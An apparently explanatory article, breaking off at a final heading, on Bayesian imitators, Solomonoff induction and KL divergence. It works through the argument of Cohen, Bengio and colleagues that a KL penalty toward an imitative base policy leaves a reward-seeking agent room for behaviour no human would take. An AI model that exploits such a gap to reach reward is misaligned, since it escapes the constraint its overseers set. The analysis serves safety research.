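# Why a Bayesian imitator of humans must give weight to actions no human has taken

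## What is a Bayesian imitator?

A Bayesian imitator is a system that predicts what a person would do next by averaging the predictions of many candidate models of that person. Models that have predicted the person's past behaviour well get more weight. In familiar situations, the models with most of the weight agree, and the average comes close to what the person does. In a situation unlike any in the data, models that have agreed on everything so far can disagree. The imitator then must give some probability to actions that no human has taken in such a situation, including actions that this person would never take.

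Suppose a software company wants an assistant that answers email as one of its sales representatives would. The assistant has learned from ten years of her messages, which mostly deal with discounts, renewals and complaints. Then a lawyer for a rival firm writes to demand a copy of a client's contract. The representative has never received such a request. She would refuse, but her emails don't establish this. They fit someone who protects her clients' documents just as well as someone who negotiates discounts in the same way but does whatever a lawyer tells her. If the assistant is a Bayesian imitator, it still gives some weight to both descriptions, and therefore some probability to sending the contract.

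*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this observation as the first step in a mathematical argument about AI systems that a predictor of human behaviour is supposed to constrain.

### Demonstrators, policies and mixtures

The representative is the *demonstrator*, the human or group of humans whose actions the assistant predicts. The assistant is the *imitator*, a system that outputs a probability for each action the demonstrator might take next. The *history*, h, is everything the demonstrator has done and observed so far, in order. Here the actions are the emails the representative sends, and the observations are the emails she receives. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action after any history. People are not perfectly consistent, so a good model of a person usually spreads its probability over several actions.

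A policy in this sense may depend on the entire history, not only on the latest message. Much of the theory of imitation learning assumes that the task restarts, as it does for a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops that assumption. Its example of where the assumption fails is also a sales representative who writes to clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could cover everything clients will ask for. Without restarts, a situation may come up only once.

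The imitator does not start with knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. It starts with a *model class*, which is a finite or countably infinite set of candidate policies, and a *prior*, which gives each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν) before any data arrive. The weights add up to one. As the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, w(ν | h). The rule multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probabilities that the candidate gave to the actions the demonstrator in fact took, and then rescales the results so that they again add up to one. The imitator's prediction is the *Bayesian mixture*, for which the usual symbol is the Greek letter xi:

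ξ(a | h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) × ν(a | h)

The probability of action a after history h is the sum, over all candidates, of each candidate's current weight times the probability it assigns to a. A candidate drops out of the sum permanently only if it assigned probability zero to something the demonstrator did. Otherwise it stays, though its weight may be very small.

Theorems about such imitators usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is infeasible in many practical settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. A larger model class makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also includes more candidates that can make different predictions in a new situation.

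### Three models updated by hand

Three candidates are enough to show the arithmetic. Customers ask the representative for discounts, and she either grants or refuses each request. The candidates are:

- *Lenient*, which grants a discount with probability 3/4 and never hands over a contract. Its prior weight is 1/2.
- *Strict*, which grants a discount with probability 1/4 and never hands over a contract. Its prior weight is 1/4.
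- *Pliable*, which grants a discount with probability 3/4, exactly as Lenient does, but always hands over a contract when a lawyer demands it. Its prior weight is 1/4.

The representative grants the first request. Lenient's weight becomes 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375, Strict's becomes 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625, and Pliable's becomes 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.1875. These add up to 0.625, the probability the mixture gave in advance to her granting the request. Dividing each by 0.625 gives new weights of 0.6 for Lenient, 0.1 for Strict and 0.3 for Pliable. She then grants the second request, refuses the third and grants the fourth.

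| | Lenient | Strict | Pliable | Mixture's probability that she grants the next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| After she grants | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| After she grants again | 0.643 | 0.036 | 0.321 | 0.732 |
| After she refuses | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| After she grants once more | 0.643 | 0.036 | 0.321 | 0.732 |

On discounts, the mixture is already close to Lenient's 0.75. When the lawyer's message arrives, Lenient and Strict give probability 0 to sending the contract and Pliable gives probability 1, so the mixture gives 0.321. Lenient has twice Pliable's weight in every row because the two candidates gave the same probability to everything the representative did. The probability of 0.321 is large because Pliable is one of only three candidates. In a larger class it can be far smaller, but it has a lower bound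 that depends on how simple the odd candidate is.

Where candidates disagree about the data, the wrong ones lose weight very fast. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda ran a simulation with about half a million candidates, in which the demonstrator picks restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency. Each candidate consists of twelve numbers, four for each client, each giving the probability (1/3, 2/3 or 1) that the client's next restaurant should have a certain feature. One client always wanted a Michelin star. After 44 recommendations for that client, the hypothesis that the probability of wanting one was 2/3 had a posterior weight of roughly (2/3)^44, or one in 56 million. No run of starred restaurants, however long, would reduce that weight to zero.

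### The universal prior

The mixture formula doesn't specify which candidates to include or how much weight each should start with. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed an answer meant to cover almost every problem of induction, which he treated as extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols. In one of his models, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, print that sequence. In the modern version, *Solomonoff induction*, the model class contains essentially every model that a computer program can express, and models with shorter programs start with more weight.

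The measure of simplicity here is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or computes a thing. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of "the string of one million ones", which a line of code with a short loop can print. A record of a million fair coin tosses is just as long, but the shortest program for it almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole record. There are 2^1,000,000 binary strings of that length and fewer than 2^999,980 programs that are more than 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. The exact value of K depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other.

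The *universal prior* gives a model the weight 2^−K, where K is the length of its shortest program in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a model whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. No program may be the beginning of another program, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. The codes 0, 10 and 11 satisfy this rule, and their lengths give weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the prior in the example above.

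Hutter describes the construction as a combination of two old maxims. Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, and Epicurus' principle of multiple explanations is the rule of keeping every explanation that fits. The universal prior gives simpler explanations more weight but never gives any explanation zero weight. The nonzero weights leave some probability on sending the contract, and the preference for simplicity affects how much.

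No computer can run this ideal. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a string requires knowing which shorter programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can determine that. Cohen and colleagues prove that some program comes arbitrarily close to the mixture's probabilities as its computing time grows, but the proof gives no way to tell how close it is at any moment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest a class limited to programs that run in linear time, which makes their imitator computable but only marginally more practical. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) constructed a related agent that considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computation time is of the order t × 2^l, so it doubles with each extra bit of program length.

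Theorists use the ideal anyway, mainly because they can prove strong results about it. If the true model is in the class, the mixture's total expected prediction error over an endless sequence is finite, and Hutter (2007) shows that no other prior with a short program can improve on the bound by more than a constant. He quotes Solomonoff's 1997 remark that the method, though incomputable, can serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) makes the philosophical case for it. Cohen and colleagues give another reason, which applies to negative results in particular. They call Solomonoff induction "simply a formalism for unbelievably careful and open-minded probabilistic reasoning", and infer that its failure is a reason to be wary of real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. This inference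 is plausible but unproven, since a practical learner might avoid the failure by being less open-minded than the ideal.

### KL divergence and its two directions

Comparing an imitator with a demonstrator takes some measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The measure in most of this literature is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. For two distributions p and q over actions,

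KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Suppose p is generating actions, and an observer doesn't know whether the source is p or q. The divergence is the average evidence per action in favour of p. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits, and an event of probability r carries −ln r nats of information. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the divergence is not formally a distance, though engineers often call it "KL distance". In particular, its value changes when p and q are swapped.

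The lawyer's demand shows how much it can change. Let there be two actions, refuse and send. The representative would send the contract with probability one in a million, and the imitator gives that action one in a hundred. Then

KL(representative ‖ imitator) = 0.999999 × ln(0.999999 / 0.99) + 0.000001 × ln(0.000001 / 0.01) ≈ 0.010 nats

KL(imitator ‖ representative) = 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) ≈ 0.082 nats

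The imitator's probability of sending the contract is ten thousand times the representative's. This barely affects the divergence from representative to imitator, which weights each action by how often the representative takes it. If she would never send the contract, that divergence stays at about 0.010, while the divergence from imitator to representative becomes infinite.

Imitation training makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, which is the forgiving direction in this example. A network learns to predict human text by lowering its log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to what the human wrote. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gives the standard derivation, in which the expected log loss equals the demonstrator's unpredictability, which no imitator can reduce, plus KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator). Lowering the expected loss therefore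 lowers that divergence.

The same objective is used to train robots from demonstrations, where it is called behavioural cloning. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) writes it as an average over the situations in the demonstration data, so situations outside the data contribute nothing to it. Hutter's guarantee for the universal mixture bounds the KL divergence in the same direction, from the true model to the mixture. Totalled over an endless sequence, this divergence is at most K × ln 2 nats, where K is the complexity of the true model in bits. For a demonstrator whose policy has a thousand-bit program, the total is at most about 693 nats.

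### Where the question comes from

The question arose from the way developers tune language models. They first train a network to predict human text. Then they apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive high numerical rewards more likely. Rewards are imperfect, and a policy that maximises them alone may exploit their errors. The usual precaution, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to KL(tuned policy ‖ reference policy). The reference is often a model trained only by imitation, and Cohen and colleagues call it the *base policy*.

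The penalty thus runs in the opposite direction from the training that produced the base policy. If the representative herself were the reference, a tuned policy that always sent the contract would incur a penalty of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, and the penalty would be infinite if she would never send it. With her imitator as the reference, the same policy incurs a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The extra probability that the imitator gives to inhuman behaviour hardly matters while it only predicts, but it reduces the penalty once a reward-seeking learner seeks out such behaviour.

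Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were tuned with such a penalty. Practice has since varied more. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for reinforcement learning on language models, dropped the penalty for models that reason at length, on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty because it stabilised training, and periodically reset the reference policy.

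The mathematics dates from Solomonoff's 1964 theory of predicting sequences of symbols. Hutter (2003) extended it to action with AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using a universal mixture over possible environments. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda applied the same mathematics to the demonstrator, so that the candidates are models of a person. The 2024 paper, by Cohen and Hutter with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, placed a Bayesian imitator inside the penalty, and appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. In its formal setting, trusted humans take the first k actions and a reward-maximising agent takes over from there. The humans need to be trustworthy only in that they would avoid the particular outcomes the designers want to prevent.

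## Why can past behaviour not settle what a person would do in a new situation?

In the example with Lenient, Strict and Pliable, no number of discount requests could distinguish Lenient from Pliable. The example was built to include such a pair, but in a broad model class every candidate has a partner like this. Data about familiar situations cannot remove the share of the weight that these partners hold together.

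### The switching-model argument

Cohen and colleagues define an *event* as a set of histories, which in practice is a condition that one can check against everything done and observed so far. Their example is the condition that the next action will probably result in an email to the White House. An event is *unprecedented* if it has never happened before. For the sales representative, let E be the event that a lawyer has demanded a client's contract.

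1. Take any candidate policy ν and build a *switching model* ν′ from it. As long as E has not happened, ν′ gives the same probabilities as ν. Once E has happened, ν′ follows some other policy π, such as one that sends the contract.
2. Before E, the two models give the same probability to every action the representative takes. The product of these probabilities over the whole history is therefore the same too: ν(h) = ν′(h).
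3. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by this product, which cancels when one weight is divided by the other:

   w(ν′ | h) / w(ν | h) = [w(ν′) × ν′(h)] / [w(ν) × ν(h)] = w(ν′) / w(ν)

4. The lawyer's email arrives. The candidates predict only what the representative does, not what she receives, so the email changes no weights.
5. The switching model now follows π, so the mixture gives each action a a probability of at least w(ν′ | h) × π(a | h).

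The ratio in step 3 does not depend on the length of the history, so it is the same as it was before the representative wrote her first email.

One pair of models cannot guarantee anything, because the data might count against ν and reduce both weights together. Cohen and colleagues therefore build a switching model from every candidate in the class. Suppose each switching model has at least 1/999 of its candidate's prior weight. It keeps at least that fraction of the candidate's weight after any history in which E has not happened, so the switching models together have at least a thousandth of the total weight, whichever candidates the data favour. Under the universal prior, the fraction depends on how many extra bits the switching model's program needs.

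### A thousand discount requests

Suppose the prior odds of Lenient against Pliable are 999 to 1, and Strict has half the total weight. As before, Lenient and Pliable grant three in four discount requests, Strict grants one in four, and only Pliable sends a contract. The representative then answers a thousand requests and grants three in four.

| Requests so far | Lenient | Pliable | Strict | Probability that she grants the next request | Probability that she sends the contract if a lawyer demands it |
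|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 0.5000 | 0.500 | 0.05% |
| 4 (3 granted) | 0.8991 | 0.0009 | 0.1000 | 0.700 | 0.09% |
| 12 (9 granted) | 0.9976 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.749 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 (750 granted) | 0.9990 | 0.0010 | 3 × 10^−239 | 0.750 | 0.10% |

The imitator has almost eliminated Strict, and its prediction for the next discount now matches her habit. But Lenient still has 999 times Pliable's weight, as it did at the start. The probability of sending the contract has doubled, because Strict, which predicts a refusal, initially held half of the weight. If Strict also had a switching model at odds of 999 to 1, the last column would be 0.1% in every row.

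If she refused a lawyer's request for the contract, that would rule out Pliable, and if she sent it, that would rule out Lenient and Strict. The thousand requests could not rule out any of the three. But the imitator has to make its prediction before she replies to the lawyer, and her reply still wouldn't show what she would do if a regulator or a court asked.

### What a narrow model class costs

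The argument makes no assumption about the demonstrator. The lower bound holds whether or not the class contains her true policy, so realizability isn't required. The class must contain the switching models, though, and the class behind the universal prior does, because "run this program until E has happened, then follow π" is also a program.

A narrower class can leave them out. If the only candidates are Lenient and Strict, the probability of sending the contract is zero at every point. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's simulated travel agency also had a narrow class, since none of its half a million candidates described a client whose tastes change.

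Hutter discusses Laplace's calculation of the probability that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a toss of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and considered every bias equally likely in advance. After n sunrises in a row, this gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the sun will not rise the next day. Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, which made the probability one in 1,826,215. Each sunrise counts as evidence about every later day only because, under every hypothesis he considered, the chance of a sunrise is the same each day. Hutter finds the coin model "more than questionable" for sunrises. His universal mixture includes models in which the sun rises until a particular day and then stops. It gives day 2^20 a higher probability of being that day than a comparable random day, because a short program can specify 2^20.

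Leaving out the switching models may still be reasonable. The usual Bayesian view, as Sterkenburg describes it in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), is that every prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. A narrow class of models predicts badly when the circumstances don't suit it. Suppose a new owner buys the representative's firm after the thousand requests, and the representative refuses every discount from then on. An imitator with only Lenient and Strict, at equal prior weights, will by then consider Lenient 3^500 times as probable as Strict. Each refusal triples Strict's odds, so the two become equally probable only after 500 refusals. Even then, Strict predicts that she will grant one request in four.

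Now suppose the class consists of Lenient, with weight 0.999, and a switching model, with weight 0.001, that behaves like Lenient until the takeover and refuses everything afterwards. Each refusal multiplies the switching model's odds by four, so after five refusals it has more weight than Lenient. The imitator with the narrow class has a total log loss of about 690 nats over the first 500 refusals, while the imitator with the switching model has a total log loss of at most 6.9 nats, however many times she refuses.

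The figure of 6.9 is −ln 0.001, and it is a case of a general bound that Sterkenburg proves. The probability that a mixture gives to a whole sequence is the sum, over all candidates, of each candidate's prior weight times the probability it gives to the sequence. This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking negative logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds any candidate's by at most −ln of that candidate's prior weight. This holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. If the takeover changes nothing, including the switching model therefore adds at most −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, to the imitator's total loss compared with Lenient's.

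No computable imitator can learn to predict every possible person. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of sequences of zeros and ones, we can compute a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A person whose actions matched this sequence would be following a definite rule that the predictor would never learn.

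### Why not set the probability to zero?

If a designer removed the leftover probability by giving zero weight to every model in which the representative does something outrageous, no later evidence could restore those models, because Bayes' rule keeps a prior weight of zero at zero. Hutter shows how much this can matter with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Suppose a scientist considers every proportion of black ravens between 0 and 1 equally likely in advance. The hypothesis that the proportion is exactly 1 then has a prior probability of zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it. If there are a million ravens and the scientist has seen a thousand, all black, the probability that the rest are black too is only about 0.1%. If half of the prior weight goes to the hypothesis that all ravens are black, the same thousand observations raise its probability to 99.9%.

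An imitator that rules out an action altogether has a worse problem. If every candidate gives probability zero to sending the contract and the representative sends it, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and the updated weights are undefined. Sterkenburg quotes the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who wrote that such a predictor would "go into a coma". A mixture can still update its weights as long as at least one of its candidates gave the action some probability.

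Logarithmic loss leads to the same conclusion. If a person takes an action to which the imitator gave a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 nats. At a probability of one in a million, it is 13.8 nats. At zero, the loss is infinite, and no number of accurate predictions can offset it. By comparison, giving a 0.1% probability to sending the contract adds about 0.001 nats of loss if the representative refuses. Some standard statistical rules still give unseen outcomes a probability of zero. Under a prior named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, an observer who has seen only black ravens is certain that the next one will be black. Hutter calls such predictions "unacceptably overconfident".

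Some of the leftover probability is also accurate, because people do act in new ways in new situations. The representative's record contains no email in which she refuses a lawyer, so refusing would be as novel as sending the contract. The imitator therefore has to divide nearly all of its probability among actions without precedent. Even if she would never take a particular action, the imitator "doesn't know enough to rule it out", as Cohen and colleagues write. Suppose a thousand representatives have identical records on discounts, and exactly one of them would send the contract. The right forecast for a representative picked at random is 0.1%. That is too high for 999 of them, but their emails don't show which 999. A designer who knows that a particular representative would never send a contract can build this into the prior. That knowledge comes from the designer rather than from her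 past behaviour, and it covers only the situations the designer has thought of.

### Goodman's riddle

Philosophers know this problem as the *new riddle of induction*, which Nelson Goodman published in 1946 and developed in a 1955 book. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and no one has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue. But the next one will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. The grue hypothesis is thus a switching model built from the green hypothesis, and the event is the end of the observations made so far.

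As Neth explains in *Random Emeralds*, both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, so only their priors can favour one over the other. In one example, there are four emeralds, each green or blue. Every number of green ones, from none to four, is equally likely, and so is every order for a given number. The probability that all four are green is then 1/5. Two green and two blue emeralds can come in six orders, so the probability of two green followed by two blue is 1/5 × 1/6, or 1/30. The odds are 6 to 1 in favour of all green, and they are still 6 to 1 after the first two emeralds turn out to be green.

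In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober argues that the difference in priors has to come from theories about the world, for instance that emeralds share a microstructure and that microstructure determines colour. He argues that a record of the past, taken alone, doesn't even show what the future will *probably* be like. In an example adapted from his, someone fills an urn with 1,000 balls, tossing a fair coin for each to decide whether it will be red or green. Someone else then draws 250 balls without putting any back, and all of them are green. The probability that all 1,000 balls are green has risen enormously, from 2^−1000 to 2^−750, but the probability that the next ball is green is still one half. The draws ruled out every combination of colours that conflicted with them, but didn't change the probabilities for the colours of the other 750 balls.

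The usual reply to Goodman, that the green hypothesis is simpler, depends on the choice of vocabulary, as Hutter notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). Let *grue* mean green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and let *bleen* mean blue until 2020 and green afterwards. In a language whose basic terms are grue and bleen, "all emeralds are grue" is the simpler statement. Under the universal prior, a change of language can change a switching model's weight only by a bounded factor, so it can never reduce that weight to zero.

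According to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), no solution to the riddle has been widely accepted in the seventy years since Goodman's book. The argument about imitators doesn't depend on finding one, because a good solution would explain why models like "all emeralds are grue" deserve a low prior weight, and the weights in the discount example are already low. The argument would fail only if there were a reason to give such models a weight of exactly zero.

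Neth's solution limits the prior probability of a hypothesis such as "the first five emeralds are green and the rest are blue". If an observer samples emeralds at random, and an emerald's colour has nothing to do with when it turns up, then every order of a given set of colours must be equally likely. Five green and five blue emeralds can appear in 252 orders, so with ten emeralds in total the hypothesis can have a prior probability of at most 1/252. With fifty emeralds, the maximum is 1 in 2,118,760.

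This strong result assumes random sampling, and Neth describes cases where that assumption fails. If green emeralds are lighter than blue ones and lie nearer the surface, miners will find the green ones first. A long run of green then gives much less reason to expect more green further down. The representative's emails are more like those first emeralds than like a random sample. Her record is full of discount requests because they are common, and it lacks the lawyer's demand because that is a different kind of request. A ceiling derived from random sampling therefore doesn't apply to models that make different predictions about how she would answer the lawyer.

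### Can an imitator extrapolate normal behaviour?

When the paper by Cohen and colleagues appeared, one reader objected in an online discussion that a reinforcement learner also has to extrapolate, from the rewards it has received to the rewards it can expect. If it can do this reasonably in a new situation, the reader argued, then an imitator can probably extrapolate from the normal behaviour it has seen to normal behaviour in that situation. Imitation would then not obviously be more limited than reinforcement learning.

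The objection is fair as a point about the imitator's best guess, which in the discount example is that the representative will refuse, with a probability of 99.9%. It is also right that the problem is not unique to imitation, because the switching-model argument applies to rewards too. Suppose the assistant has always received a high reward for satisfying the person who wrote to it. A model in which the high rewards continue forever fits the record no better than one in which they stop when a rival's lawyer writes.

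But Cohen and colleagues' argument is about the remaining 0.1%, which better extrapolation doesn't remove. A rule for continuing normal behaviour amounts to a prior that gives switching models little weight. To remove the 0.1%, the rule would have to give those models no weight, which has the drawbacks described above.

It may also be unclear which continuation of a person's behaviour is the normal one. Protecting clients and doing what people ask are both ordinary behaviour for a sales representative, but they lead to opposite answers to the lawyer, and a sensible observer might model the representative either way. In this respect people are harder to extrapolate than emeralds, since almost everyone agrees that a series of green emeralds naturally continues with green ones.

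Another reader replied that rewards can extrapolate further than behaviour. A person can recognise a won game of chess, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria as a good result, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. The paper's theorem describes a case like this, in which the designers supply the goal as a short program. In the reinforcement learning version, the program adds up the rewards. The agent still has to predict which rewards its actions will bring, but it doesn't have to work out what counts as success. It has to predict the demonstrator's behaviour using only the record of what the demonstrator has done.

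The comparison is more even when the reward comes from a model trained on human judgements, since both the reward model and the imitator can then be wrong in a new situation. This gives little reassurance, because the reward model may give a high score to an action that no human would take and that the imitator has not ruled out.

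## How much probability must remain on a novel action?

In the discount example, the starting odds of 999 to 1 for Lenient over Pliable were an assumption. Under the universal prior, the odds follow from the number of extra bits a program needs to include a switch.

### The cost of a switch in bits

Let s be any program that computes a candidate policy. Its switching version, s′, contains s, a test for the event E, a program for some other policy π, and a few instructions that connect them. The switching version applies the test to every stage of the history so far and runs s or π depending on the result.

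K(E) is the length of the shortest program that prints 1 for every history in which E happens and 0 for every other history. E must therefore be a condition that a program can always decide. K(π) is the length of the shortest program for π. The connecting instructions take some fixed number of bits, d, whatever s, E and π are. No program is the beginning of another, so a computer that reads s′ can tell where one part ends and the next begins. Therefore

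length of s′ ≤ length of s + K(E) + K(π) + d

Let Δ stand for K(E) + K(π) + d. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so s′ starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s. As before, the ratio stays the same until E happens:

w(s′ | h) ≥ 2^−Δ × w(s | h)

Now add up both sides over every program in the class. The weights w(s | h) add up to one, so

Σ_s w(s′ | h) ≥ 2^−Δ × Σ_s w(s | h) = 2^−Δ

The sum must not count any switching program twice. If two candidates behave alike until the lawyer writes and differently afterwards, their switching versions compute the same policy. Cohen and colleagues avoid double counting by giving every program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, even if another program computes the same policy. The two switching versions are then separate programs with separate weights, so both belong in the sum.

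Once E has happened, all the switching programs follow π. The mixture therefore gives any action a at least this much probability:

ξ(a | h) ≥ 2^−Δ × π(a | h)

The true figure may be higher than this lower bound. The lawyer's email makes many conditions true for the first time, such as "a lawyer has written", "someone has demanded a document" and "a rival firm has made contact". Many policies would also send the contract in response. Each pair of a condition and a policy has its own set of switching programs, so their contributions add up. The test for E may also need fewer than K(E) extra bits. A program that predicts the representative's emails well probably already contains routines for distinguishing kinds of correspondent, and a switching program could reuse them.

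### An illustration with 29 bits

Suppose that in some programming language the test for "a lawyer has demanded a client's contract" takes 10 bits, the policy "send whatever the latest message asks for" takes 12, and the connecting instructions take 7. A thousand-bit program for the representative then has a switching version of 1,029 bits, and a million-bit program has one of 1,000,029. In both cases the switching version has this fraction of the original's weight:

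2^−10 × 2^−12 × 2^−7 = 2^−29 = 1/536,870,912

The imitator's probability of sending the contract must therefore be at least just under 2 in a billion, which corresponds to 29 × ln 2, or about 20 nats of surprise. If the policy π sent the contract only half the time, the lower bound would be half as large. The odds of 999 to 1 between Lenient and Pliable likewise correspond to a difference of about ten bits.

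These bit counts are invented, and nobody could replace them with exact ones, because K is uncomputable. As Hutter notes, a computer can only approach it from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs. But any working test for E is at least K(E) bits long, so substituting its length for K(E) still gives a valid lower bound on the probability, and a shorter test raises that bound.

The inequality also holds for whole sequences of actions. All the switching programs keep following π after E, so the mixture gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it. The factor applies once, however long the sequence is. Suppose a hundred requests for documents arrive after the lawyer's email, and π sends a document each time. The imitator gives a hundred compliant replies in a row a probability of at least 2^−29. If it gave each reply a probability of 2^−29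 independently, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 10^−873.

The difference arises because, by Bayes' rule, each compliant reply in the history lowers the weight of the programs that predicted a refusal and raises the weight of the switching programs. As the imitator predicts each of the hundred replies in turn, it can assign a probability of one half or less to at most 29 of them, because 30 such replies would push the probability of the sequence below its lower bound of 2^−29. It therefore gives compliance a probability above one half for at least 71 of the replies.

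### Theorem 1

So far π has been a fixed policy with a known program. Cohen and colleagues are interested in policies that pursue a goal, and their Theorem 1 applies the same construction to them. The goal is a utility function, U, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every complete history of m steps. V* is the highest expected utility achievable from the present history onwards. The expectation uses the universal mixture as a model of the environment, so the mixture now predicts both the demonstrator's actions and the observations that follow. Cohen and colleagues keep a separate set of weights for each task.

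The theorem is as follows. There is a constant d such that, for every utility function U and every event E, if E happens for the first time after history h, then for any target v below V* some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h))] / log 2

The divergence covers all actions from that moment to the end of the m steps. The policy π can therefore come arbitrarily close to the best achievable utility while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a sum of program lengths. The demonstrator's policy doesn't appear in the formula.

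K(E) has the same meaning as before. K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the utility of a complete history. The constant d is larger than in the fixed-policy version because it also covers the code that searches for a good policy. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, enough code for "a search tree, Bayes' rule, and a few if statements". It doesn't depend on E, m or when E happens.

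As above, the proof builds a switching program from each program in the class. The switching program behaves like the original until E happens and then searches for a policy with expected utility above v. The search is the only new part, and it accounts for the last term in the formula.

### The number that stops the search

A search needs a rule for when to stop. With the universal mixture, that rule cannot be to stop as soon as the expected utility exceeds v, because no program can compute the mixture's probabilities exactly.

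A program can approach some quantities from below. To estimate the expected utility of a policy in an environment that is itself a program, it can try every possible string of random bits in parallel. Whenever a run finishes, it multiplies the probability of that string by the utility of the resulting history and adds the product to a running total. Utilities are never negative, so the total never falls. Once the total passes a threshold, the true expected utility must be above that threshold too.

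Predictions from the mixture lack this property. The probability of the next observation is the weight of the programs that predicted both the past and that observation, divided by ξ(h), the probability that the mixture gave in advance to the past. Both the numerator and the denominator rise as the computation continues, so the fraction may rise or fall, and if it passes v, it may not stay above v.

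The solution is to multiply through by the denominator, ξ(h). The expected utility times ξ(h) can be approached from below, and it exceeds v × ξ(h) exactly when the expected utility exceeds v. If the mixture gave the history a probability of one in a million and the target v is 0.9, the search stops when the product exceeds 0.0000009. The program can't compute this number, so it must contain the number, which takes K(v × ξ(h)) bits. If the target is too high, the search never stops, which is why the theorem requires v to be below V*.

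The number depends on a history that has not happened when the prior is set, but this is not a problem because the class already contains a switching program for every computable threshold. The history only determines which of these programs are relevant.

How fast does this term grow? Cohen and colleagues call it "harder to understand" than the others and point out that v is free to vary, so that one can choose it to make the product a simple number. Hutter's bounds on K allow a more definite answer. Suppose the mixture gave the representative's whole history a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. An arbitrary number of that size might take a million bits to write down. But the threshold can be a power of two, and some power of two always corresponds to a target of at least half of V*. The program then needs only the exponent, which is about a million. Hutter gives the bound

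K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n + a constant

The first two terms add up to about 29 bits when the exponent is a million, and to about 40 bits when the history is a thousand times as surprising and the exponent is about a billion. Adding seven more binary digits to the threshold brings the target within 1% of V*.

The term can therefore grow with the history, but only logarithmically. Cohen and colleagues describe their result as independent of the amount of training data except through the complexity of E. This is slightly overstated, because ξ(h) also changes with the data. Eleven extra bits add less than 8 nats to the divergence, but they cut the guaranteed probability by a factor of about 2,000, which is a large reduction if the probability itself matters.

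The growth may often be smaller. A switching program receives the history as input, so it can use the history's length to compute the threshold. If the surprise per message has stayed roughly constant, the program can multiply it by the number of messages and needs extra bits only to correct the result.

In the fixed-policy version, the term disappears. The policy "Send whatever the latest message asks for" involves no search, so it needs neither U nor a threshold, and its lower bound depends on the history only through E. A planner that searches for a fixed number of computing steps also counts as a fixed policy. Its program has to specify the number of steps, but even an enormous number can have a short description, such as 2^1000. This planner's expected utility is not guaranteed to exceed a chosen target.

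### Bits and nats

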